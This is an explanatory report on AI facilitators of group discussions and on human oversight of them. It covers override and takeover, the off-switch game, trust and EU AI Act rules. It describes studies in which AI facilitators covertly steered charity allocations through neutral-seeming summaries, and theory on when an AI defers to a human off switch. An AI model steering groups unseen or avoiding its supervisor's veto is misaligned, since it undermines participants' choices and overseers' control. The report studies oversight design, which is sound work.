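# Human Oversight of AI Facilitators: When to Take Over and How It Affects Participants' Trust

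## What AI facilitators do and what human oversight of them involves

A facilitator helps a group talk and decide without having a say in the decision. Workshops, citizens' assemblies and mediations have long used facilitators, who until recently were people. An AI facilitator is a computer system that does part or all of this work. It is now usually a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind ChatGPT) with some software around it. It may summarise what people have said, prompt quiet members, question an agreement that came too quickly, or draft a joint statement. Human oversight means that a person, the supervisor, watches the system and has authority over it. Systems differ greatly in how much supervisors see and how fast they can act.

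### Facilitating, deciding and removing posts

The International Association of Facilitators takes its definition of a facilitator from Roger Schwarz's handbook *The Skilled Facilitator*. In Eastern Kentucky University's reproduction of the definition, a facilitator is someone whom every group member accepts, who is "substantively neutral" and who has no authority over the decision. The facilitator diagnoses how the group is working and intervenes to help it solve problems and make decisions better. An intervention is anything the facilitator says or does in the conversation, even a reminder about the time. Similarly, a mediator helps the parties to a dispute communicate but "has no authority to impose a solution", according to the mediation notes of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law.

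Unlike facilitators, arbitrators have formal authority, and AI is now entering their work too. AAA-ICDR (2025), the American arbitration body, announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases argued on documents alone. *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* (Sullivan, Shack and Henry) describes how a human then reviews the AI's determination (ADR is alternative dispute resolution, the settling of disputes outside court). That reviewer has a finished text to check, whereas a facilitator makes a series of small moves that each affect the conversation within seconds. Those moves can do harm even without formal authority, because the choice of what to summarise or whom to prompt can shift what the group decides, an influence known as steering.

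Facilitation also differs from content moderation, which is the flagging and removal of unwanted posts. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, distinguish the two because facilitation covers much more, such as explaining the rules, welcoming newcomers, balancing participation and helping people improve their points. The two overlap in their more severe measures. Human facilitators tend to start with mild measures, then escalate to threats, and use disciplinary action only as a last resort.

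Even specialists can persistently confuse facilitation with content moderation. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked specialists in computational social science to mark where they would step into a discussion. In pilot rounds the specialists kept acting as content moderators, so the researchers added training and changed the answer categories to prevent this. A supervisor with a moderator's habits may well watch for insults and overlook a polite meeting in which three people do all the talking.

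Researchers also haven't agreed on when a facilitator should intervene. Tsirmpas and colleagues found three standards in earlier research. Under the first, a facilitator should intervene when the discussion would otherwise derail; under the second, whenever a professional facilitator would have spoken; and under the third, only when observers agree that someone should. These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same transcript. For example, a facilitator saying "Thank you Joe" after an introduction counts as an intervention under the professional standard, doesn't count under the derailment standard, and is doubtful under the observers' standard. Complaints that an AI facilitator interrupts too much therefore assume a standard, whether or not the people making them realize it.

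### Where AI facilitators work now

Public deliberation offers several examples. The *Online Deliberation Platform* of Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy hosts small video discussions in which an automated moderator manages the speaking queue and a timed agenda. Organisers have used it for national events in Chile, Canada and the United States. Another Stanford group launched a platform in Washington, DC, with an AI agent that writes follow-up questions to keep a discussion moving, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a format in which the AI also drafts consensus statements and participants vote on them between rounds.

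Other civic tools take input from too many people for a single guided conversation. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, lists Polis, which maps clusters of opinion across large groups, and Engaged California, a state programme whose first topic was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. These tools condense thousands of written contributions into themes. Like a facilitator, they summarise what participants say, but a supervisor has no live session to step into and can only check the summaries.

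Microsoft sells an agent called Facilitator for workplace meetings in its Teams software. It looks for an agenda, asks the participants for goals if it finds none, runs a countdown timer and writes notes that everyone can edit. These tasks are mostly clerical. Keeping time is less likely to steer a discussion than questioning a consensus is, but a record of "key decisions" can still contain important errors.

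AI has more latitude in dispute mediation. Dyspute.ai offers an AI mediator called Adri for small two-party disputes, such as those over a withheld security deposit. According to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, it interviews each party privately and then immediately proposes a non-binding settlement, which the parties accept, reject or counter. Researchers have begun to study such systems under controlled conditions. For example, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compares disputes with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator and no mediator.

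### One system, step by step

The text-chat facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) is a good one to examine in detail because the researchers published its instructions. It runs as a loop.

1. Every ten seconds the software checks the chat for new messages from participants.
2. When it finds one, an LLM called the evaluator reads the recent conversation and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. The options are a summary, a nudge to someone who has contributed little, and a devil's-advocate message, which makes the case for a rival to the option the group is settling on. The evaluator also writes a short justification for each score.
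3. The software takes the highest score. If it is 70 or lower, the AI stays silent.
4. If it is above 70, another LLM, the generator, writes the message in fewer than 75 words.
5. Before sending, the software looks at the chat again. If someone has spoken meanwhile, it drops the message and starts over with the newer conversation.

The evaluator uses written cues to score the need for each kind of message. A nudge scores higher when one or two voices dominate or when a member has said nothing in the last eight to ten lines. Rapid agreement without objections raises the score for a devil's advocate, and several topics running in parallel raise it for a summary. All three scores drop if the AI has recently sent a message of the same kind or if the discussion has only just started. The scoring guide labels 60 to 70 a moderate need and 80 to 100 a strong one, so the cut-off of 70 stops the AI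 from sending a message unless the need is rated more than moderate. The researchers chose 70 from that scale and tried it on pilot conversations, but they acknowledge that an empirically validated rule would be better. The cut-off determines how often a group hears from the AI, so setting it is as much a matter for oversight as any single message.

A supervisor would want to know that the instructions also bar the generator from revealing what type of intervention it is making. A participant who reads a devil's-advocate message therefore sees strong reasons for a rival candidate but isn't told that the AI would have argued against whichever candidate was ahead.

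To test the system, Córdova and colleagues recruited 138 groups of three strangers and had each group choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The task was a hidden profile, a standard design in group psychology in which members must pool what they know to find the right answer. Each candidate had ten attributes, of which everyone saw four and each member saw two more that the others did not. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the other two had three each, but the researchers divided the information so that each member's sheet favoured a different candidate. The AI knew the names of the attributes but not the ratings.

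Of the 46 groups without facilitation, 15 (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate. An AI posted messages to everyone in another 46 groups and wrote to each member privately in the remaining 46. In each of these two conditions, 26 groups (56.5%) succeeded, and the odds of success were 2.69 times those of unassisted groups (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). The interval suggests that the benefit is probably real but could be small or very large.

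Success required all three members to agree, and facilitated groups were considerably more likely to vote unanimously at all. Despite the devil's advocate, they also sent nearly 60% more messages signalling agreement. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups resolving their last disagreements. The researchers suggest something similar for the private version, whose groups did better without sharing significantly more private information about the best candidate.

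This is direct evidence that an AI facilitator can help a live group, but it offers no evidence about oversight. No human facilitator ran any of the groups, so the 56.5% figure does not show whether a trained person would have done better. No supervisor with the power to block messages watched the chats, so the study did not test the benefits and drawbacks of human override either. The participants were strangers who met once, by text, to discuss a question with a correct answer, whereas a residents' panel debating housing has no single correct answer to find.

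### Degrees of human involvement

A human can enter a loop like this one at several points, and where they enter determines which mistakes they can still prevent.

The tightest form of control is approval, where the AI drafts each message and the supervisor decides whether to send it. This is difficult in a fast conversation. In the hiring experiment, the typical gap between messages was 14 seconds, and the software discarded any draft if a new message appeared first. A supervisor who took 15 seconds to read and approve each draft would lose many of them. Relaxing the rule would let the AI post remarks after the conversation had moved on. Approval works better for outputs that are less urgent, such as a consensus statement that participants will vote on in the next round.

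In a looser form of oversight, the AI posts on its own while a supervisor watches and can interrupt. Adri adopted this approach after testing a version with no human involved. According to Mediation Magazine, a human mediator can now see the private interviews, votes and confidential feedback, gets a notification when, for example, a party has not engaged for three days, and decides case by case whether to step in. The mediator has time to do this when a dispute unfolds over days. In a live discussion, the supervisor has to notice a problem, judge it and act while people are still talking, and will sometimes be too late to stop the message that caused it. Similarly, organisers and presenters can switch off Microsoft's agent during a meeting, but the notes it has already taken remain.

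Review afterwards is the loosest of the three forms of oversight. The supervisor reads the record after the session, corrects what they still can and changes the settings for next time. They can easily fix a wrong line in the minutes at that stage, but not the effect of a nudge that embarrassed someone into silence. In a system like Córdova and colleagues', a reviewer can also examine the times when the AI considered speaking but did not, if the organiser keeps the evaluator's scores and justifications. The justifications need some caution, since an LLM's written explanation may not match what produced the score. An organiser can combine the three forms, for instance by approving joint statements, watching the discussion live and reviewing a sample of sessions later.

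In an invented example, six residents meet by video to advise their council on library opening hours. An AI facilitator runs the discussion while a human supervisor watches. Twenty minutes in, the AI drafts a summary saying that everyone accepts Sunday closing, although one resident has objected twice. The supervisor blocks the summary and has the AI write a new one. This is an override, which is any act by which a human blocks, changes or reverses what the AI does. Later, two residents start trading personal remarks while the AI keeps announcing the time left. The software alerts the supervisor. This alert is an escalation, a signal that a session needs a human, which can also come from a participant or from the supervisor's own judgement. The supervisor tells the group that a person will lead for a while, silences the AI and works through the quarrel. This is a takeover, the strongest kind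 of override, in which the supervisor replaces the AI as facilitator for some or all of the session. Ten minutes later, the supervisor restates what the group has agreed, enters it into the system and lets the AI resume, which completes the handback.

The alert would have been a false alarm if the two residents had only been joking. If the software had not sent an alert and the quarrel had driven someone out of the meeting, that would have been a miss.

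### What participants trust, and when they should

Trust is a participant's willingness to rely on the process or on whoever facilitates it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate this attitude from two things that surveys often mix with it: whether the system deserves trust, and whether people act on what it tells them. In one cross-cultural study they cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. The study looked at individuals taking advice, so it applies to group discussion only by analogy, but it is still a good reason not to treat questionnaire answers as a record of what participants relied on. Trust is also separate from approval of the outcome, since people can like a decision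 and distrust the way the group reached it.

Everett and colleagues also argue that the question "do people trust AI?" is too broad unless it specifies which AI and what task. Trust in a supervised session also needs to be specified, because participants may rely on more than the AI. Trusting the AI means expecting its summaries to be accurate and its prompts even-handed. Trusting the supervisor means expecting a competent person to pay attention and act if necessary. Trusting the process means trusting the whole arrangement, including the organiser, who chose the software, wrote its instructions, appointed the supervisor and will decide what, if anything, to do with the result. A resident on the library panel might think little of the AI but still rely on the process because a mediator she knows is watching. Her neighbour might find the AI faultless but expect the council to ignore the panel's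 advice.

Feedback from Adri's early testers illustrates how easily these are confused. Jackson, a founder, told Mediation Magazine that many of them would have felt more comfortable with "a human somewhere involved in the process". He was passing on informal feedback, and it is unclear from the remark what the testers wanted the human for. They may have doubted the proposals, or wanted somebody to complain to.

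Trust is warranted when it matches how well the process and its oversight work. Everett and colleagues call this calibration, and it fails when participants avoid a sound process or rely on a poor one. Participants often cannot check how well the process works. Weinberg points out that people who contribute to a large consultation have to trust an AI summary they cannot verify, and that such summaries tend to understate disagreement.

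Live groups show the same gap. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. Participants preferred having an AI facilitator and gave inclusiveness as their main reason, yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI shifted allocations, by up to 5.5 percentage points for some charities. These groups had no human supervisor. Where there is one, participants can misjudge the supervisor too, because being told that someone is watching reassures them equally whether that person is following one discussion or forty.

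## Deciding whether a human must be able to override the AI

An AI facilitator needs a human who can override it if the harm a supervisor would prevent outweighs the cost of supervision and the harm from the supervisor's own mistakes. Organisers can estimate this with simple arithmetic, based on how much harm the AI's bad interventions do and how often a supervisor would recognise them. Human control is also favoured because participants may not notice how the AI influences them, somebody has to answer for the process, and organisers may owe participants a person to turn to. Organisers should consider these reasons separately because they require different kinds of oversight. Preventing harmful messages requires someone who can block them, whereas hidden influence may be easier to find in the records of many sessions.

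### The AI may misread the group

In one transcript from the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, an AI facilitator clearly misread a participant's proposal. Three strangers were dividing a donation between a rainforest charity, a children's charity and aid for Sudan, while the AI kept averaging their proposals. One participant, given the pseudonym Swan, wanted 20% for the rainforest and 40% for each of the others. Near the end Swan typed "40-40-20" and fifteen seconds later added that the 20 was for the rainforest. The AI still entered 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan. It announced a combined proposal of 21% for the rainforest and 45% for Sudan, when Swan's real figures would have given 14% and 52%. The discussion closed four seconds later. The mistake did not bind the members, because they then entered their final allocations individually, but a supervisor following the chat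 could have caught it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) helps estimate the value of being able to catch such mistakes. It models a robot whose goal is to serve a human but which is uncertain about what the human wants. The robot is considering an action worth some amount u to the human, where u may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

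Suppose the human knows u and chooses sensibly. Waiting then yields u whenever u is positive and zero otherwise. A robot that cannot consult anyone can only go by the average: it acts if the average is positive and switches off if not. The value of the human's veto is the difference between the two:

E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

Here E is the average over everything that might be true. The value is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns something about u from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to show why a robot that is uncertain about its goals would not disable its off switch. If the action is a facilitator's message and the off switch is a supervisor's power to block it, the same formula measures the value of a veto to the group.

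Suppose a message is worth +2 to the group with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3. If every message is sent unchecked, the average value is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2. A supervisor who blocks every bad message and no good ones raises this to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the veto adds an average of 1.2 per message.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If a supervisor blocks good messages and passes bad ones at the same rate e, the average becomes 1.4 − 2.6e. This is higher than the 0.2 average without a supervisor only if e is below about 46%. A supervisor who decides by coin toss would lower the average from 0.2 to 0.1.

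The permitted error rate falls quickly as the AI improves. If only 5% of messages are harmful, unchecked messages average 1.7 and a perfect veto raises this to 1.9, so the supervisor helps only if they err less than about 9.5% of the time. In general, the veto helps if the supervisor's error rate e is below min(G, B) / (G + B), where G is the average benefit from good messages (1.4 in the first example) and B is the average harm from bad ones (1.2). Because B combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is, even a fairly error-prone supervisor can be justified when harm is rare but disastrous.

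| Good messages | Harmful messages | Unchecked average | With a perfect veto | Veto pays if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, worth +2 | 30%, worth −4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 46% |
| 95%, worth +2 | 5%, worth −4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 99%, worth +2 | 1%, worth −100 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 34% |

These values are invented, and nobody has measured them for a live group. An organiser can still use the rule by running trial sessions and estimating how often the AI's messages go wrong and how much harm the worst messages could do. A workplace meeting with a timekeeping AI probably belongs in the middle row. A mediation between former partners may be closer to the bottom row, because one careless disclosure could end the talks or endanger somebody.

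The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. In the 5% case, a supervisor who misses half of the harmful messages but wrongly blocks only 1% of the good ones still adds about 0.08 per message, while one who catches every harmful message but blocks 15% of the good ones makes the group worse off. When the AI is mostly right, a supervisor should therefore block a message only when fairly sure it is harmful.

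The human in the game knows their own wishes, which are the ones that count, but an AI facilitator's supervisor is usually an outsider who, like the AI, has to guess what the group wants. Swan's case was easy because the right figures were in the chat. Judging whether a quiet member would welcome a prompt is much harder, and the supervisor may have little advantage over the AI there.

### Supervisors who are fallible, biased or expensive

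A constant error rate is a crude assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, the chance of letting through an action of value u is 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β at 2, a supervisor would wrongly block the +2 message 27% of the time but let the −4 message through only 12% of the time. The average result in the first example would then be 0.88, far better than with no supervisor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the theory to any pattern of human error and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

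Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car should have no off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could not tell good driving from bad. An adult supervisor can be in a similar position. Someone who joined halfway through, or who barely follows the language the group is speaking, may be allowed to intervene but not know enough to do it well.

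Bias is worse than random error because it pushes decisions in one direction. Suppose the supervisor of a residents' panel on library hours privately wants the library to close on Sundays. The supervisor might block accurate summaries of the case for opening and approve slanted summaries of the case against it. Under the off-switch model, a veto helps only if the human is, on average, more likely to allow better actions. A supervisor whose approvals depend on a private agenda can fail that test while seeming attentive. Human supervisors can't be assumed to be neutral. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) examines how non-neutral moderators affect group decisions.

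Oversight can still be useful when human supervisors are biased. One AI system may run hundreds of sessions, and any bias it has will recur in all of them. Supervisors' biases differ, so an organiser can partly balance them by rotating supervisors between sessions. Each group still needs protection from its own supervisor's bias. The organiser can require a written reason for each override, show that reason to participants, and bar anyone with a stake in the decision from supervising. Supervisors who can only block messages also have fewer ways to steer the group than those who can take over and speak.

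The standard game also treats human feedback as free. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out that the game's main results depend on this assumption, as Freedman and Gleave had shown earlier. If checking a message lowers the organiser's payoff by c, the value of the veto falls by c.

One of Parisi and colleagues' facilitators sent about four messages per five-minute discussion, or some 47 an hour. A supervisor watching one group at an assumed wage of $30 an hour would therefore cost about 64 cents per message. In the 5% example, where even a perfect veto adds just 0.2, that wage is worth paying only if the organiser values a good message at more than about $6.40. In the 30% example, the figure is about $1.10. Supervising a routine five-minute stand-up meeting will often not be worth the cost. Parisi and colleagues make a similar point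 about human facilitators, whom organisations rarely pay for meetings that short. However, the power to override does not require constant attention. A supervisor might cover several sessions and come when called, but would notice less.

### Influence that participants cannot see

The case for a veto has so far been based on visible mistakes, but an AI can also steer a group with messages that all look reasonable. The best direct evidence comes from the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues. Each group held three five-minute text discussions, each about a different set of three charities. Before and after each discussion, every member individually divided a notional budget among the three charities. The researchers then paid out $7,200 according to the final allocations, giving more weight to groups that agreed more.

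The researchers ran two studies, in which a few people took part twice. In the first, 204 people tried facilitators built on three AI models, all with the same brief instructions. In the second, 675 people in 225 groups had one discussion without a facilitator and two with AI facilitators. One AI facilitator summarised the discussion, and the other asked questions when it found problems from a list, such as early agreement without reasons or one person dominating.

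Neither facilitator in the second study significantly improved consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. There was little room for improvement, since the median unfacilitated discussion ended in complete agreement. Participation did not become more equal either. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner. Members still preferred to have an AI facilitator, although they sent slightly fewer messages when one was present, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

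The allocation of the money did change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less under the questioner than in unfacilitated discussions, and 3.8 points less under the summariser. In the first study, one of the models appeared to favour an animal welfare charity, but the comparison is weaker because that study had no unfacilitated groups of its own.

The researchers had not planned to look for steering and call the analysis exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would arise by chance. The two shifts against the women's charity were significant at p < 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for them, but another team should repeat the test. The worry is that an unelected and supposedly neutral party changed the result. This doesn't show that the facilitated groups decided badly, because there is no correct share for a women's charity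 and unfacilitated groups have their own distortions, such as deferring to whoever speaks first.

Parisi and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests how a neutral-sounding AI can do this. Someone proposes an unusual split, perhaps half-seriously. In an ordinary chat the others might ignore it, but the AI repeats it in exact figures and asks what everyone thinks. The proposal becomes an anchor that later suggestions adjust from, and it looks more legitimate because an apparently impartial party has repeated it. The AI then asks members one by one whether they can accept it, so anyone who objects now holds up the group.

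One published discussion followed this course in under three minutes. The first speaker suggested 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans. Another had split everything between the animal charities but said they could "definitely change". The AI restated this as possibly leaving the orphans' charity with nothing, asked whether the group was firm on that, and soon asked everyone to approve a 50/50/0 split. All three accepted, with about two minutes left. They may have chosen that split anyway, because they all liked animals. But it was the only proposal the AI asked them to approve, and it came from one member's tentative position.

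How much the summariser wrote may add to the effect. In the second study, it wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, while the three members combined wrote 128. It had instructions not to suggest allocations or add ideas, but allocations still shifted. Restating unusual proposals explains why allocations moved, especially for charities on which people differ widely, but not why the women's charity lost money instead of gaining it.

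None of the survey questions in Parisi and colleagues' appendix asks about trust, so they do not support the paper's report of greater trust alongside the steering, which would make the steering especially worrying. The closest questions ask whether participants were satisfied with the outcome, felt heard, thought the group worked well and felt comfortable with the AI. In the second study, average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator, and feeling heard averaged 4.5 without one and 4.4 with either facilitator. The study therefore supports only the narrower claim that people preferred facilitators that steered them, which is weak evidence of willingness to rely on the process.

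### Whether a supervisor would notice

A supervisor watching the animal-charity discussion would have read polite, mostly accurate summaries, with no obvious message to block. Detecting a shift of 5.5 points requires comparing many groups with and without the AI, which neither participants nor a supervisor watching one session can do.

Garber and colleagues studied a related problem in theory, using a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. In their example, an AI has code that would delete files on a human's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the code suits. The outcomes are worth between −5 and +5. If the AI always waits for permission, the best average is 1. If it runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average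 rises to 1.75. The average rises because mistakes with the old code do little harm, and because the human, who cannot see which code the AI has, would otherwise block some runs that would have turned out well.

Asking permission every time can be the worse policy even when the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues show that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. In facilitation, however, each side usually knows something the other doesn't. An AI can count every speaking turn, for example, while a supervisor may know that two participants fell out last year. If the AI could tell the supervisor everything it observes, the supervisor could safely have the final say. The effects of partial communication are less predictable, and Garber and colleagues found cases where it made the AI defer less often under the best joint strategy.

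The objection that supervisors may not notice steering has more practical replies. A supervisor who cannot see a statistical shift can still learn to spot the AI behaviour that causes it, such as opening a summary with one member's figures or asking for approval before anyone has offered an alternative. Organisers can also compare decisions across sessions, ideally with some unfacilitated groups as a baseline, and rewrite the AI's instructions if the results are skewed, for instance by telling it to list every proposal or none. Hidden influence is therefore a good reason for humans to control the settings and keep the records, but a weaker reason to have someone ready to interrupt.

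### Someone to answer for the process

Suppose the library panel recommends Sunday closing and a resident complains that the AI's summary left out her objection. She can reasonably expect an explanation, a correction if she is right, and consequences if somebody was careless. An AI can produce an explanation or an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, a workshop draft in political theory, Pressly (2026) similarly argues that people can alter or delete an AI system that takes part in democratic debate but cannot punish it, though they can hold its owners and programmers to account.

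Under the accountability argument, whoever answers for the session must also have had some control over it, because it is unfair to blame people for events they had no power to change. Naming a supervisor as responsible does little for the resident, beyond giving them someone to be angry with, if the organiser gives that supervisor no way to stop the AI.

People can control an AI facilitator before or after a session as well as during it, so this does not establish that every session needs a live override. A council officer who chose the software, tested it, approved its instructions and can reopen the panel's conclusions can be held responsible without watching any discussion live. Manufacturers are responsible for their products on much the same basis. A live override becomes necessary when later correction would come too late, for example when an AI mediator's message would disclose something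 that one party said in confidence. For a disputed line in a summary, a right to have the record corrected may be enough.

Live supervision can even make it less clear who is responsible. The vendor can blame the supervisor for not stepping in, while the supervisor can say they had only three seconds to react to a message. An organiser can prevent some of this by writing down beforehand who is responsible for each of the following: the software, the conduct of the session and the use of the result.

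### A person to turn to

Some people would want a human available even if the AI never made a mistake. A participant who feels humiliated by a summary may want to protest to somebody who knows what humiliation is like. On this view, an organiser who offers only a machine shows participants too little respect.

Pressly's draft mainly argues that AI systems cannot be full partners in democratic deliberation. Citizens deliberate as equals who live under the laws they make and can hold each other to account, and none of this is true of an AI. The claim does not apply directly to an AI facilitator, which has no say in the decision and is not supposed to be a partner in this sense.

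In another part of the draft, Pressly warns that even AI systems that only assist or mediate could erode people's skills and patience. People who get used to an AI that clarifies what others mean may listen less carefully themselves and find ordinary arguments with their neighbours slow and irritating. Pressly concedes that in some studies AI moderation made participants more tolerant of opposing views, but replies that they may have become more tolerant only of those views as the AI phrased them, not of the people who hold them. The warning is a prediction about long-term habits, drawn largely from other technologies, and Pressly does not present it as proven.

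If Pressly's warning is right, a supervisor with a stop button helps little, because the AI still does the everyday work of interpreting people to each other. The warning is a reason to use AI facilitators sparingly. The claim that organisers owe participants human oversight needs a separate premise, that people subject to a process should be able to raise objections with someone who can understand and act on them. This premise seems most compelling where participants did not really choose to take part, or where the outcome affects their home, income or family. It is weaker for volunteers in a brief online discussion, some of whom might prefer not to have a stranger watching. It also requires someone participants can reach, so a silent supervisor does not satisfy it, even with full control of the software.

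### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which most AI facilitators are not. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

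Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The most relevant entry for facilitators is point 8(a), on the administration of justice. It covers AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case, as well as AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution. An introductory recital adds that the outcome of the proceedings should have legal effects for the parties. An AI arbitrator fits this well. A system that only helps two neighbours take turns and understand each other probably doesn't, since it applies no law to any facts. The case is less clear for an AI mediator that assesses each side's legal position and proposes a settlement, and its provider would need legal advice.

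According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human supervisor does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, provided they do not profile people. A tool that only schedules mediation sessions might qualify. If a provider splits a product into parts that look harmless separately but jointly influence the decision, the Commission would assess them as one system.

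Citizens' panels, ordinary workplace meetings and online discussions do not appear in Annex III, so an AI that simply facilitates them falls outside Article 14. The charity facilitators that Parisi and colleagues tested would also fall outside it. Extra features can change this. A meeting facilitator that also evaluates employees' performance may come under the employment entries, and one that infers emotions from faces or voices may come under the biometric entries or, at work, be banned outright. Annex III also lists AI intended to influence elections or referendums. A facilitator that accidentally steers a pre-referendum panel would not qualify on that ground, because the entry depends on the AI's intended purpose, not its effect.

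The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for Annex III systems, including Article 14, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

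The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms. Article 50 therefore already requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This also applies to facilitators outside the high-risk class. The residents on a library panel in the EU must be able to tell that their facilitator is an AI, but the Act does not entitle them to a human who can overrule it.

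## Finding out whether a human would do better than the AI

A supervisor only has to recognise a bad message to block it, but after taking over from the AI, they have to run the discussion. The group benefits only if the supervisor runs it better than the AI would have over the same few minutes. Researchers have compared human and AI facilitators on several tasks, and the humans rarely did better. However, most of those humans were online workers with a short set of instructions, not trained facilitators.

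The experiments also compare humans and AIs over whole sessions, whereas a supervisor usually takes over when a session is going badly. Suppose the AI does better than the human by 1 point in nine sessions out of ten, and the human does better by 5 points in the tenth. A trial would favour the AI, which is better by 0.4 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5), but a supervisor who took over only in the tenth session would still help. However, a session that goes badly under an AI may be one that nobody could rescue. To measure the benefit of takeovers directly, researchers would have to wait until a session was going badly and then choose at random whether the human took over. None of the experiments below did this, so they provide only indirect evidence about takeovers.

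### Sharing information

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI facilitators in 281 groups of five people. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose a host city for a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, like the hiring task described earlier. Thirty facts about three fictional cities clearly favoured one of them, but the researchers divided the facts so that every member's sheet favoured a different city from the best one. The four conditions, with about 70 groups each, were no facilitator, a one-off reminder to share information, a human facilitator, and an AI facilitator built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The human facilitators came from the same online pool as the participants. They and the AI had the same core instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons, and neither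 knew any of the facts.

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts than unfacilitated groups and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The human facilitators raised the count by only 0.4, which could easily be chance. They sent slightly more messages than the AI (nine versus seven), but their messages averaged nine words and the AI's averaged 79. The AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans, for instance to say that the group had not heard from them yet. Nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never addressed anyone individually.

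The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The right city won in 23% of groups with the AI, 30% with a human facilitator and 31% with no facilitator, and chance could explain these differences. If the groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI would have chosen correctly. Many of them had the evidence but still picked another city, perhaps because every member initially preferred it. By contrast, the AI facilitator in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues did improve decisions. That AI sent devil's-advocate messages and had a high threshold for speaking, whereas the AI here posted every 90 seconds. This might explain the different results, but the tasks and group sizes also differed.

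An untrained supervisor therefore has little reason to take over just to draw out information, and the experiment gives no sign that one would be better than the AI at getting a group to use that information.

Participants rated the AI higher than the humans for encouraging people to share, by 0.41 on a five-point scale, and for summarising, by 0.59. They also found it more distracting, by 0.38, though they found neither kind of facilitator very distracting. Some complained of repetition or of feeling rushed, and one felt "a bit pressured... like it singled me out". The AI wrote around 550 words in a ten-minute chat, while a human wrote about 80. An organiser who hears such complaints could shorten the AI's messages or space them out before putting a person in charge, but Alsobay and colleagues warn that this may make them less effective.

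### Keeping turns fair

Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with an AI facilitator, 47% of those with a human facilitator and 39% of those with neither a facilitator nor a reminder. The difference across conditions was only just significant (p = 0.044), in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. The AI seems to have got silent members to speak without restraining the talkative ones, since the most active member contributed about as many new facts as before. This may be why Parisi and colleagues, who measured how evenly members contributed messages, found no improvement from AI facilitation.

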